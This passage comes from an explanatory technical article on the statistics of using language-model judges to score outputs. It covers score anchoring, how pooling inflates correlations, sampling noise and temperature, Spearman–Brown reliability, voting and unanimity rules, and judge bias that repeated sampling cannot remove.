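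The human scores are an imperfect standard. They came from online essay-correction platforms, with one set of scores per essay and no record of who gave them, and noise in them lowers every correlation. Sunkavalli also used four sets of English essays that two trained people had each scored. The two people's averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. By correlation alone, the best judges look close to a second trained rater, since their correlations with one of the human raters were 0.51 to 0.69, compared with 0.62 to 0.77 for the other human.

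In an analysis that was not pre-registered, Sunkavalli then tried to correct the scores by anchoring, which means using some human-scored essays to estimate how far off a judge is. Subtracting each judge's average offset, estimated from 100 essays, reduced the average error across judges from 191 points to 160. Estimating the offset from only ten essays reduced the error to 167. Fitting a straight line instead of subtracting a constant reduced it to 154.

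Anchoring had a larger effect on pass marks. At the pass mark of 600, it cut the share of essays that passed on the human scores but failed with the strict judge, Nova Lite, from 56% to 10%. The share that failed on the human scores but passed with the judge rose from 1% to 16%, so 26% of the verdicts were still wrong. Subtracting a constant corrects severity but not disagreements about particular essays. It also can't change r, so the correlation showed no improvement even though the correction more than halved the wrong verdicts.

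The gap between judge and human scores can vary across the scale, so adding or subtracting a constant doesn't always correct it. On the Portuguese essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth and 216 below for the strongest fifth. Part of this pattern is a statistical artefact, because essays with extreme human scores include many that a human rater happened to misjudge. In a check on the English essays that avoids this artefact, the judges compressed the scale on two sets, showed no such pattern on another, and stretched the scale on the last.

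Sunkavalli also used a weighted version of kappa to test whether correcting for severity would change which judge agrees best with humans. Some neighbouring judges swapped places in the ranking, but the differences were no larger than chance would produce. Severity clearly matters for pass marks and averages, but any effect on the choice between judges was too small for this test to detect.

### What 0.79 means for two repositories

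Suppose that the reference-based and reference-free scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, the standard bell-shaped model for two related quantities. If someone draws two repositories at random, the probability that both judges put them in the same order is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

For r = 0.79, the formula gives 79%, so the judges would disagree on about one random pair in five. The two numbers match by coincidence; for r = 0.5, the formula gives 67%.

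Random pairs include many easy ones, such as an excellent repository against a terrible one. The same model gives the chance of agreement when the reference-based scores differ by a known amount:

| Difference in reference-based score | Chance that the reference-free score gives the same order |
|---|---|
| ¼ standard deviation | 59% |
| ½ standard deviation | 68% |
| 1 standard deviation | 82% |
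| 2 standard deviations | 97% |

On the ICML papers, the standard deviation of the reference-based scores across all five methods is about 0.75 points. If the reference-based scores of two repositories differ by 0.37 points, the reference-free scores will put them in the wrong order about a third of the time.

Even the best straight-line conversion from a reference-free score to a reference-based one has a typical error of √(1 − r²) = 0.61 standard deviations, or about 0.46 points. A 95% prediction range would extend about 0.9 points either side of the estimate. On a 5-point scale, that often covers the difference between "fair" and "good".

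These figures are approximate because real scores bunch near 5 and produce ties, which the normal model rules out. They also treat all the repositories as one population, which probably makes the correlation look more useful than it is.

### How pooling raises a correlation

Suppose system A's four outputs score 1, 1, 2, 2 with the reference and 2, 3, 2, 3 without it. System B's score 3, 3, 4, 4 with the reference and 4, 5, 4, 5 without it. Within each system, the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0. But over all eight outputs it is 0.80, because system B scores higher than system A both with and without the reference.

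The general formula splits the variance of each set of scores into a part between systems and a part within them. If B₁ and B₂ are the shares of variance between systems for the two judges, then

r = √(B₁B₂) × r_between + √((1 − B₁)(1 − B₂)) × r_within.

r_between is the correlation of the system averages, and r_within is the correlation after subtracting each system's average from the scores of its outputs. If r_between is 1 and r_within is 0, the pooled r is √(B₁B₂). In the example, the shares B₁ and B₂ are both 0.8, so the pooled r is 0.80.

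Differences between methods cannot explain all of Seo and colleagues' correlation of 0.79, assuming it pools all five methods. For the ICML papers, the five methods' average reference-based scores have a variance of 0.20, and the average variance within a method is 0.36, so only about 35% of the variance lies between methods. If the two sets of scores were uncorrelated within methods, the pooled correlation could not exceed √0.35 = 0.59, even if all the reference-free variance lay between methods. The judges must therefore also agree to some extent about repositories from the same method.

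The within-method correlation (r_within) implied by a pooled correlation of 0.79 depends on how much of the reference-free variance lies between methods. If half does, as the published figures roughly suggest, and the method averages correlate at 0.97, then differences between methods contribute about 0.40 to the pooled correlation. r_within would then have to be about 0.67 to account for the rest.

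That is a respectable figure, but it doesn't necessarily show that the reference-free judge can tell good code from bad for the same paper. Some papers are harder to implement than others, and if every method does badly on an unclear paper, both judges give it low scores, which raises the correlation. Suppose, for illustration, that half the remaining variance in each judge's scores comes from the difficulty of the paper, and that the judges agree perfectly on that difficulty. The correlation in the other half, which reflects how well a particular method did on a particular paper, would then be only 0.35. Seo and colleagues don't report the within-paper correlations that would settle this.

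*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff (2025)* includes "sentinel" metrics for machine translation, which are designed to expose this effect. One uses only the source text, and another uses only the reference translation. Each gives the same score to every translation of a passage, so it can't help anyone choose between them. It can still correlate with human scores across passages if it predicts which ones are hard to translate. A judge that read only the machine-learning paper and not the code could get a positive pooled correlation in the same way.

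*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured how much this matters in practice. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 chat prompts, and Landesberg compared the scores with gold labels from the dataset. The pooled correlation was 0.47, but the correlation within prompts was only 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. By the formula above, agreement within prompts contributed only about 0.06 of the 0.47.

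The judge picked the best of the four answers to each prompt 32% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. Its choices captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought. Ties made this worse, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on a scale from 0 to 100 and gave the same score to two thirds of pairs. In a separate test with two answers at a time, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the captured improvement from 21% to 61%. The judge could evidently distinguish many answers that it had scored equally. Landesberg accepts that a pooled correlation can still be suitable for comparing whole models over many prompts.

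Pooling uses every output in a single calculation, which makes the correlation more stable. Gao and colleagues compared 12 ways of measuring correlation with human scores, and pooled Pearson's r was the best overall at telling metrics apart and at ranking them consistently across two halves of the data. But a stable correlation may not measure what a researcher wants to know. For GPT-4 Turbo on a 1–5 scale, the correlation with human ratings was 0.92 for system averages, 0.51 pooled and 0.31 within systems, and a researcher could report any of the three as the judge's correlation with humans.

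The remedy is to compute the correlation within each task and then average the results, as Chen and colleagues do for most of their benchmark. A study can also report the pooled and system-level figures if it labels each one.

### How uncertain the coefficient is

A correlation computed from a sample has a margin of error. The usual method converts r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), computes an interval for z, and converts its ends back to r. With r = 0.79 and 90 independent points, the 95% interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.86. Over that range, the two sets of scores would put between 75% and 83% of random pairs in the same order.

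The interval would narrow to 0.75–0.82 if the 450 repositories were independent points, but they aren't, because each of the 90 papers has five. Repositories for the same paper share its difficulty, its missing details and the official repository used as the reference. If that official repository takes an unusual approach, all five reference-based scores may fall together. The fifth repository for a paper therefore adds less information than a repository for a new paper would.

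A standard solution is to resample whole papers. The researcher draws 90 papers at random with replacement, keeps all five repositories for each, recomputes the correlation, and repeats this about a thousand times. The spread of the results gives the confidence interval. Landesberg resampled whole prompts this way and obtained an interval of 0.23 to 0.30 for the correlation within prompts.

Resampling papers accounts for uncertainty from the choice of papers in the benchmark, but it can't show what would happen with other systems, because every sample includes the same five methods.

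### Similar systems and small leaderboards

Correlations also depend on how varied the outputs are. Suppose the relationship between two sets of scores stays the same, with the same slope and scatter, but the standard deviation of the reference-based scores shrinks to a fraction *u* of its former size. The correlation becomes

r′ = *u*r / √(1 − r² + *u*²r²).

A correlation of 0.79 falls to 0.54 if the range of scores halves, because the differences the judge has to detect become smaller relative to its errors. PaperCoder's own reference-based scores on ICML papers have a standard deviation of 0.54, compared with 0.75 for all five methods together, and this alone would reduce the correlation from 0.79 to about 0.68. Developers usually compare versions of one system, so they tend to work in this narrower range.

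A few extreme systems can have the opposite effect and inflate the correlation. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) re-examined metrics from a 2019 translation competition. One of them, YiSi-2, is reference-free because it compares a translation with the source sentence. Over 22 English–German systems, its correlation with human scores was 0.92, close to the 0.97 of BLEU, which uses references. Without two outlying systems, YiSi-2's correlation fell to −0.01 and BLEU's to 0.81.

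Outliers can also make a correlation misleadingly low. On English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave one poor system a very high score, which lowered the metric's correlation from 0.13 to −0.77. Rank correlations are less sensitive to extreme values. In an example by Deutsch and colleagues, adding one distant point to a noisy set of scores raised Pearson's r to 0.99, while Kendall's τ was 0.82.

The correlation between method averages in Paper2Code doesn't seem to depend on an outlier. Without the lowest-scoring method (Abstract) and the highest (PaperCoder), the system-level correlation on the ICML papers is still 0.94. But only three methods remain, and three points often lie close to a line by chance. Mathur and colleagues found that correlations over four systems were extremely unstable. On German–English, BLEU had a correlation of 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for those ranked first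 to fourth.

Kendall's τ provides little information when it compares rankings of only a few systems. Six systems form 15 pairs, so if there are no ties, each pair that changes order moves τ by 2/15, or about 0.13. One disagreement gives a τ of 0.87, two give 0.73 and three give 0.60. Two judges ranking six systems at random would reach at least 0.60 about 7% of the time. A leaderboard of six systems therefore can't reliably separate a judge with a true τ of 0.6 from one with a true τ of 0.9.

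Gao and colleagues tested every pair of metrics on HANNA, a dataset of stories from six systems, for a difference in correlation with human scores. They then averaged the p-values, where a low average means that the test can tell metrics apart. System-level τ gave averages between 0.21 and 0.26 across the dataset's six criteria, compared with 0.07 to 0.14 for pooled Pearson's r, and was the worst of the 12 correlation measures on every criterion.

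Five methods form only ten pairs. Two judges that ranked the methods at random would produce the same order once in 120 attempts on average, so the matching order in Paper2Code is unlikely to be luck. It is much weaker evidence that the judges would agree on where to rank a sixth method close in quality to one of the five.

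## How much noise repeated sampling and averaging remove

Paper2Code reports a correlation of 0.79 between average scores, each typically taken over eight samples. Averaging removes some of the noise in a judge's scores, which usually raises the correlation, so someone who runs the same judge only once should expect a lower figure.

### Why the same prompt gets different scores

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives each candidate token a number zᵢ, and the software that runs the model turns these numbers into probabilities:

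pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

At temperature T = 1, the software samples from the model's probabilities, and lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens. Suppose a judge at T = 1 would give a repository a score of 5 with 60% probability and a 4 with 40%. The chance of a 5 rises to 69% at T = 0.5 and 88% at T = 0.2. At T = 0, the software always takes the most likely token, so the score is always 5.

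If a judge writes an explanation before it scores, as in Paper2Code, chance also affects every word of the explanation. The score may be lower in a run where the explanation happens to mention a missing training loop than in a run where it doesn't.

The effect of temperature varies between tasks. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), an LLM judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The mean of the five scores still had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with the true level at every temperature, probably because the responses came from three widely spaced levels. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found little effect when DeepSeek-V3.2 marked structured physics questions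 without a reference solution. Its average error stayed between 0.185 and 0.197 at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Average error doesn't directly measure variation between runs, but large swings in individual marks would have raised it.

Setting the temperature to 0 usually reduces the variation without eliminating it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* measured how often a judge's choice between two answers differed from its most common choice. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut this flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In *MÖVE*, GPT-4o mini's scores still varied with the temperature at 0 and the random seed fixed.

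Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't control. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and this changes the text that follows.

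Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company used software that kept the order of additions fixed whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. This software is slower. In a separate test, its best version took 42 seconds for a job that standard software finished in 26.

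Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured how this variation affects judges' verdicts. Four judges, all on Google's cloud platform at temperature 0, made each comparison ten times. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9% of comparisons on average. Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of comparisons, and on the rest two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Across the four judges, disagreement between runs ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ayyagari did not test what caused the variation.

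Making a judge more repeatable doesn't necessarily make it more trustworthy. Suppose a judge picks answer A over answer B 60% of the time under one wording of the prompt and 40% of the time under another. At temperature 0 it always picks A under the first wording and B under the second. Runs with the same wording now agree perfectly, but the verdict depends entirely on which wording is used.

In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B on 40 comparisons and 48 wordings. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the chance that two runs of the same prompt would disagree from 35% to 0.6%, but their measure of dependence on wording rose from 0.011 to 0.054. For a researcher who uses only one wording, temperature 0 turned some of the sampling noise into repeatable error, which more runs would not remove.

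Cached responses can also hide noise. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) asked nine judges to score each output three times, but the service relaying the requests had stored the earlier responses and returned identical copies for 99.8% of the repeats. The judges looked perfectly consistent until Anand noticed the duplicates from their response identifiers.

### The mean of k samples

Write the score of output *i* on run *j* as

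Xᵢⱼ = Tᵢ + eᵢⱼ.

Tᵢ is the average score that output *i* would get over an unlimited number of runs (T does not stand for temperature here). It combines the output's quality, the judge's severity and the judge's repeatable error. The sampling noise eᵢⱼ has mean zero and variance σₑ².

If the runs are independent, their variances add, so the sum of *k* noise terms has variance kσₑ². Dividing a quantity by *k* divides its variance by k². The noise variance of the mean is therefore

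kσₑ² / k² = σₑ² / k.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* estimated a noise variance of 0.359 on a scale from 1 to 10, which is a standard deviation of 0.60 points. About 95% of single scores would then fall within 1.2 points of their long-run average. For a mean of eight samples, the standard deviation is 0.21 and the margin is 0.4 points. Halving the noise takes four times as many samples, so the first few extra runs help most. If a server returns stored copies, the runs are not independent and averaging them doesn't reduce the noise.

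Whether noise of 0.60 points is a problem depends on how much the outputs differ. Let σ_T² be the variance of Tᵢ across outputs. The reliability of a single score is

ρ = σ_T² / (σ_T² + σₑ²).

This ratio is also an *intraclass correlation*, the expected correlation between two runs of the judge on the same outputs. The runs share only Tᵢ, so their covariance is σ_T², and each has variance σ_T² + σₑ². Two runs are enough to estimate the noise variance roughly, as half the average squared difference between their scores.

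Replacing σₑ² with σₑ²/k gives the reliability of a mean of *k* samples:

ρₖ = σ_T² / (σ_T² + σₑ²/k) = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

This is the *Spearman–Brown formula*, which psychologists have long used to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when they lengthen it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports single-score reliabilities of 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini. The formula then predicts:

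| Samples per output | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.575 | 0.774 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Solving the formula for *k* gives the number of samples that a target reliability ρ* requires:

k = ρ*(1 − ρ) / (ρ(1 − ρ*)).

Reaching a reliability of 0.90 takes seven samples from GPT-4o-mini or three from GPT-4.1-mini. In Sunkavalli's essay data, one or two runs were enough to reach 0.80.

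Like a correlation, reliability depends on how varied the outputs are, so these figures don't apply to other sets of outputs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* nearly all the answers were good, with averages of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so there was little spread to detect. If the answers had varied twice as much with the same noise, σ_T² would have been four times as large, and GPT-4o-mini's single-score reliability would have been 0.84, the same as it gets from averaging four samples.

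Zhu shows that such a coefficient can depend heavily on which outputs are judged. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked constructed answers against ten-item checklists, and Zhu computed KR-20, a coefficient for how consistently the checklist items rank the answers. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, changing only how much the answers differed moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. A low coefficient may therefore mean that the outputs are alike, and a high one is little evidence that the judge is right.

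### How noise lowers a correlation

Let X be a reference-based score with long-run average T_X, and Y a reference-free score with long-run average T_Y. If the noise in the two scores is independent, it adds nothing to their covariance, which equals the covariance of T_X and T_Y. But it does add to the variance of each score. The standard deviation of X is that of T_X divided by √ρ_X, where ρ_X is the reliability of X, and the same holds for Y. Putting these into the formula for Pearson's r gives Spearman's *attenuation formula*:

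r_observed = r_true × √(ρ_X ρ_Y).

Here r_true is the correlation between the long-run averages. Noise can only pull the expected correlation toward zero.

Suppose that r_true is 0.85 and both scores have a reliability of 0.575. With single scores, the expected correlation is 0.85 × 0.575 = 0.49. Averaging eight samples per score raises each reliability to 0.92 and the expected correlation to 0.78. Both correlations describe the same judge with the same validity, but a reader who saw only the two results would probably call the judge mediocre in the first case and good in the second. More samples would raise the expected correlation toward 0.85 but not beyond it.

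Averaging only one of the two scores helps less than averaging both. If the reference-free score is the mean of eight samples and the reference-based score is a single sample, the expected correlation is 0.62.

Paper2Code's 0.79 is therefore a correlation between averaged scores. Seo and colleagues don't report the reliability of o3-mini-high, so readers can't calculate the correlation for single scores. For illustration, if a single score had GPT-4o-mini's reliability of 0.575 and each average used eight samples, one reference-free sample would correlate at about 0.63 with the averaged reference-based score. A developer who runs the judge once per repository to save money can't cite the 0.79 as evidence for those single scores.

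Dividing an observed correlation by √(ρ_X ρ_Y) gives an estimate of r_true, known as a *disattenuated* correlation. This estimate is useful for judging whether two protocols measure the same thing apart from noise, but it overstates the correlation between the scores people will actually use, because those scores still contain the noise.

Correcting only for noise in the human ratings is sometimes best, such as when those ratings are the standard and the judge will run once per output. Dividing the correlation by √ρ for the human ratings estimates how well the judge's single-run scores track the humans' long-run average, including the effect of noise in the judge's scores.

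The accuracy of a disattenuated correlation depends on the reliability estimates used to correct it. Those estimates should come from the same outputs, prompts, temperature and number of samples as the correlation, and the noise in the two scores must be independent. A judge that gives both scores in one response violates this independence, since a harsh explanation may lower both. Reports should include the uncorrected correlation as well so that readers can see how much the correction changed the result.

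The correction also widens the margin of error. With 90 independent outputs, an observed correlation of 0.49 has a 95% interval from 0.31 to 0.63. Dividing by 0.575 gives an estimate of 0.85 and an interval from 0.55 to 1.10, which extends past the maximum possible correlation of 1. Taking more samples is much better than correcting for having too few. With eight samples averaged, the observed correlation of 0.78 would give a corrected interval from 0.75 to 0.93. Both calculations treat the reliabilities as known exactly, so the real uncertainty is larger.

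### Mean, median and votes

Samples can be combined in ways other than taking the mean. Suppose eight runs score a repository 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 3 and 1, and each run passes if it scores 4 or more.

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.875 | Fail |
| Median | 4 | Pass |
| Majority vote | 6 of 8 runs pass | Pass |
| Fail only if every run fails | 2 of 8 runs fail | Pass |
| Pass only if every run passes | 6 of 8 runs pass | Fail |

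The choice of rule decides the verdict here, so researchers should fix it before they look at the scores.

A single badly wrong run can distort a mean. The single 1, for example, might come from a run in which the judge misread the file structure. A median is largely unaffected by such a score, but a median of whole numbers is nearly always a whole number, so it leaves many ties that a mean would break. When the noise is normally distributed and there are many samples, a median also needs about 57% more samples than a mean to reach the same precision.

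Majority voting suits verdicts such as "A is better" or "correct". If a judge gives its more common verdict with probability *p* on each run, and only two verdicts are possible, the majority of three independent runs matches that verdict with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.87, that is 95%.

Real judges need far more votes than they would if their instability were spread evenly across tasks. *The Coin Flip Judge?* had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two answers to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per pair at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority. A single run matched the 50-run majority 87% of the time, but reaching 95% took 11 votes, instead of the three that would be enough with evenly spread instability. On about half the tasks, the judges almost always gave the same verdict, and three votes were enough. On the rest, reaching 90% took 15 votes,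 and 50 votes were too few to reach 95%.

Repeated voting is not a practical way to settle the closest cases. If a judge prefers answer A 55% of the time, it takes about 270 votes for the majority to favour A with 95% probability. Calling the two answers a tie takes fewer votes and is more informative.

The figure of 11 votes has several limits. It comes from two small models made by one company, on answers chosen to be close in quality. The simulation drew its votes from the same 50 runs that defined the majority. The order of the answers varied at random between runs, so the order may have caused some of the flips, rather than sampling noise. Eleven votes recover the judge's usual verdict, but that verdict may be wrong, and the study had no gold labels to check it against.

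Researchers often show the two answers in both orders to cancel a judge's preference for whichever comes first, but this can produce ties. A judge that always picks the first answer will split four votes 2–2 if each order is used twice. Feng and colleagues found that Qwen produced more of these ties at temperature 0. With the same votes, their estimate of temperature 0's effect on accuracy changed by almost ten percentage points depending on whether they left ties undecided or settled them with a coin toss.

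### Unanimous panels

Unlike voting, requiring unanimity makes one verdict harder to reach. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes its use at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. The company's reference-free judges look for failures such as false claims or the mishandling of a student in distress, and staff then review the flagged outputs. A judge runs up to five times on an output and flags it only if every run returns a fail. The runs stop at the first passing verdict, so most outputs need only one call.

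If each run fails an output with probability *q*, and the runs are independent, *k* runs flag it with probability qᵏ:

| Chance that one run fails the output | Majority of three | All three | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 97% | 73% | 59% |
| 99% | 99.97% | 97% | 95% |

Requiring a unanimous vote removes nearly all doubtful flags, but it also misses many failures that a majority vote would catch. This can be worthwhile when reviewers get too many false alarms. On MagicSchool's test set of 2,482 cases, the original judges raised 4,002 flags, of which only 0.6% were real failures. After the changes, they raised 88, of which 49% were real.

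Repeated runs produced only part of this improvement. For three of the judges, increasing the number of runs from one to three with the same rubric cut flags by about 40% on average. Rohlfs and colleagues attribute most of the overall gain to rewritten rubrics, although they did not test each change separately. Five of the final judges run only once. One of these, the reading-level judge, went from flagging 11% of cases to none after changes to its model and rubric.

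The final judges still caught all 570 severe failures in a second test set. Those failures were designed to be unmistakable, so they belong near the bottom row of the table. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge that this result doesn't show how many moderate failures the panels now miss.

The opposite rule, requiring every judge to approve, makes sense when wrongly accepting something is worse than wrongly rejecting it. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) tests this rule on database code, using committees of different models. Each extra judge makes the committee stricter, unlike extra runs in MagicSchool's panels, which make them more lenient.

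### Reading the score from the probabilities

A judge's probabilities can sometimes replace repeated sampling. Just before the model writes a score, software can read the probability of each possible score and compute the weighted mean, Σ s × p(s). This takes one call and gives the value that the average of repeated samples would approach as their number grows. G-Eval, a 2023 method for grading text with GPT-4, was an early use of the idea.

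The judge might give one repository a 5 with probability 90% and a 4 with probability 10%, and another a 5 with probability 55%, a 4 with probability 25% and a 3 with probability 20%. At temperature 0 both score 5, but their probability-weighted means are 4.9 and 4.35.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the weighted mean with the likeliest score, which is what a judge gives at temperature 0. They measured how often four judges identified the better of two responses. The weighted mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons across models, datasets and prompts. These are the results for two of the judges on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known preferences, when each judge scored responses from 1 to 9 without explaining itself:

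| Rule | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest score | 84.0% | 72.2% |
| Median | 84.6% | 73.6% |
| Mean, rounded to a whole number | 85.2% | 75.0% |
| Mean | 88.0% | 79.3% |

Most of the gain from using the mean score comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and on those pairs the mean still identified the better response 72% of the time. On the other pairs, the mean and the most likely score were about equally accurate.

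The method works less well when the judge explains itself first. The explanation largely determines the score, so the probabilities reflect that one explanation rather than the range the judge might have written. Wang and colleagues found that explanations cut the average spread of GPT-4o's probabilities on RewardBench by more than half. With the weighted mean, judges that scored responses did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. The study did not test averaging over many explained runs, which is what Paper2Code does. Explanations are probably worth keeping for a task as complicated as checking a repository against a paper, and repeated sampling is then the way to average over them. Repeated sampling is also the only option when a model's provider doesn't reveal the probabilities.

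### When more outputs beat more samples

A benchmark usually reports the mean score of a system over *n* outputs. If the outputs are a random sample of what the system might produce, the variance of that mean is

(σ_T² + σₑ²/k) / n.

Averaging over more outputs reduces the error in the mean score from both differences between outputs (variance σ_T²) and judge noise (variance σₑ²), while scoring each output more times reduces only the error from judge noise. With a fixed budget of B = nk judge calls, where n outputs are scored k times each, the variance of the mean score is (kσ_T² + σₑ²)/B, which is smallest at k = 1. If new outputs are free, scoring the same output twice is therefore never better than scoring a new one.

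For a noisy judge, take the split from *The Coin Flip Judge?*, with σ_T² = 0.55 and σₑ² = 0.45, so that the total variance of a single score is 1:

| Outputs | Samples each | Judge calls | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 8 | 800 | 0.078 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.074 |
| 800 | 1 | 800 | 0.035 |

Even for this noisy judge, averaging eight scores per output reduces the standard error by only 22%. Adding 64 outputs to the original 100 and scoring each once would give the same reduction with 164 calls instead of 800.

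Outputs are rarely free, however. If producing one costs c_o and each judge call costs c_j, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to set

k = √((c_o/c_j) × (σₑ²/σ_T²)).

With the variances above, if an output costs 50 times as much as a judge call, it is worth sampling the judge about six times per output. Eight samples is therefore reasonable in Paper2Code, where each repository takes many model calls to write and the benchmark has only 90 papers.

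Comparing two systems on the same tasks cancels out differences in task difficulty. The variance of the average difference is (σ_D² + 2σₑ²/k)/n, where σ_D² is the variance across tasks of the difference between the systems' long-run scores. When the systems are similar, σ_D² can be small, so noise makes up more of the total variance and repeated samples help more.

Ayyagari's data suggest that the choice of prompts still tends to be the largest source of uncertainty. On Arena-Hard, with Gemini 2.5 Pro judging each prompt once, six of the nine neighbouring pairs on a ten-model leaderboard were too close to separate statistically. The number was still six when Ayyagari averaged away the judge's noise, leaving only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Across seven combinations of judge and benchmark, judge noise made one more pair too close to separate in one case and none in the other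 six.

The results from *MÖVE* fit this pattern. *MÖVE* scored each of 200 outputs per task ten times, and the scores for a single output had a standard deviation of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 outputs, that should give a 95% interval about 0.014 wide for the mean, and the reported widths range from 0.009 to 0.021. These intervals are narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones but about as wide as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

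Anand gives a fuller formula for comparing systems when several judges each score the same items several times. With nᵢ items, nⱼ judges and nᵣ runs, the error variance of a system's score is

σ²_si/nᵢ + σ²_sj/nⱼ + σ²_sij/(nᵢnⱼ) + σₑ²/(nᵢnⱼnᵣ).

The first term arises because systems do better on some items than others, and the second because judges favour different systems. The third covers a judge's particular reaction to one system on one item, and the last is sampling noise. More runs reduce only the last term, which is already divided by the number of items and the number of judges. Adding items does not reduce the second term either. When Anand applied the formula to MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversation questions, with six current judges, the reliability of a single judge's system scores levelled off just below 0.80 however many questions were added.

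The best number of samples therefore depends on what the scores are for. A leaderboard (sense (a)) gains most from more tasks, and one to three samples are usually enough. Someone choosing between two particular outputs (senses (b) and (d)) can't add more outputs, so they can reduce the noise only by taking more samples. A small pilot, with perhaps five runs on each of 50 outputs, estimates the noise variance and shows which kinds of output cause it.

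Extra samples help most on close cases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* recommends five to ten runs on everything, then 20 to 50 on the comparisons that remain uncertain. MagicSchool's panels similarly save calls by not rerunning outputs that pass on the first run.

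## Why stable judges that agree can still share an error

Averaging more samples reduces only sampling noise. If a judge misreads an output the same way on every run, its average score will still be wrong. Other judges may misread it the same way, so agreement between judges doesn't rule out a mistake either.

### What the average converges to

As *k* grows, the mean of *k* scores approaches the judge's long-run average Tᵢ, which includes its severity and repeatable error. If bᵢ is the sum of those two, the expected squared distance between the mean and the output's true quality is

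bᵢ² + σₑ²/k.

Averaging more samples reduces the noise in a judge's score but not its bias. Suppose a judge overrates the lease answer that deserves a 2 by 1.5 points on average, with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.6. The typical error is 1.62 points with one sample, 1.51 with eight and 1.50 with an unlimited number. The margin of error around the mean falls from 1.2 points to 0.4 and then to zero, so a researcher becomes more certain of a score that is still 1.5 points too high.

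Majority voting can make the verdict less accurate. If a judge reaches the right verdict on 40% of runs, the majority of three runs is right 35% of the time, and the majority of eleven is right 25% of the time.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how often judges repeat their own errors. They sampled each judge several times at temperature 0.7 on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges. Errors on different runs correlated at 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax judges. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Using five votes instead of one gained about eight pairs and left accuracy below the 50% expected from random guessing.

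Their statistical model explains why repeated voting helped so little. The model gives each pair of answers its own probability of being judged correctly, and the correlation between runs measures how much that probability varies from pair to pair. At a correlation of 0.95, nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1, so the judge is almost always right or almost always wrong about a given pair. The model's predictions for repeated voting on LLMBar had a median error of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for predictions that treated the votes as independent.

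A large study of judges at temperature 0 found the same split between stability and correctness. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges. For 16 of the judges they measured both test–retest reliability, which is how well a judge's verdicts agree with its own verdicts on another run, and position bias. They defined position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons that the answer in the first position wins, when every pair appears in both orders. Two judges combined a reliability above 0.95 with a bias above 0.10:

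| Judge | Test–retest reliability | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 |

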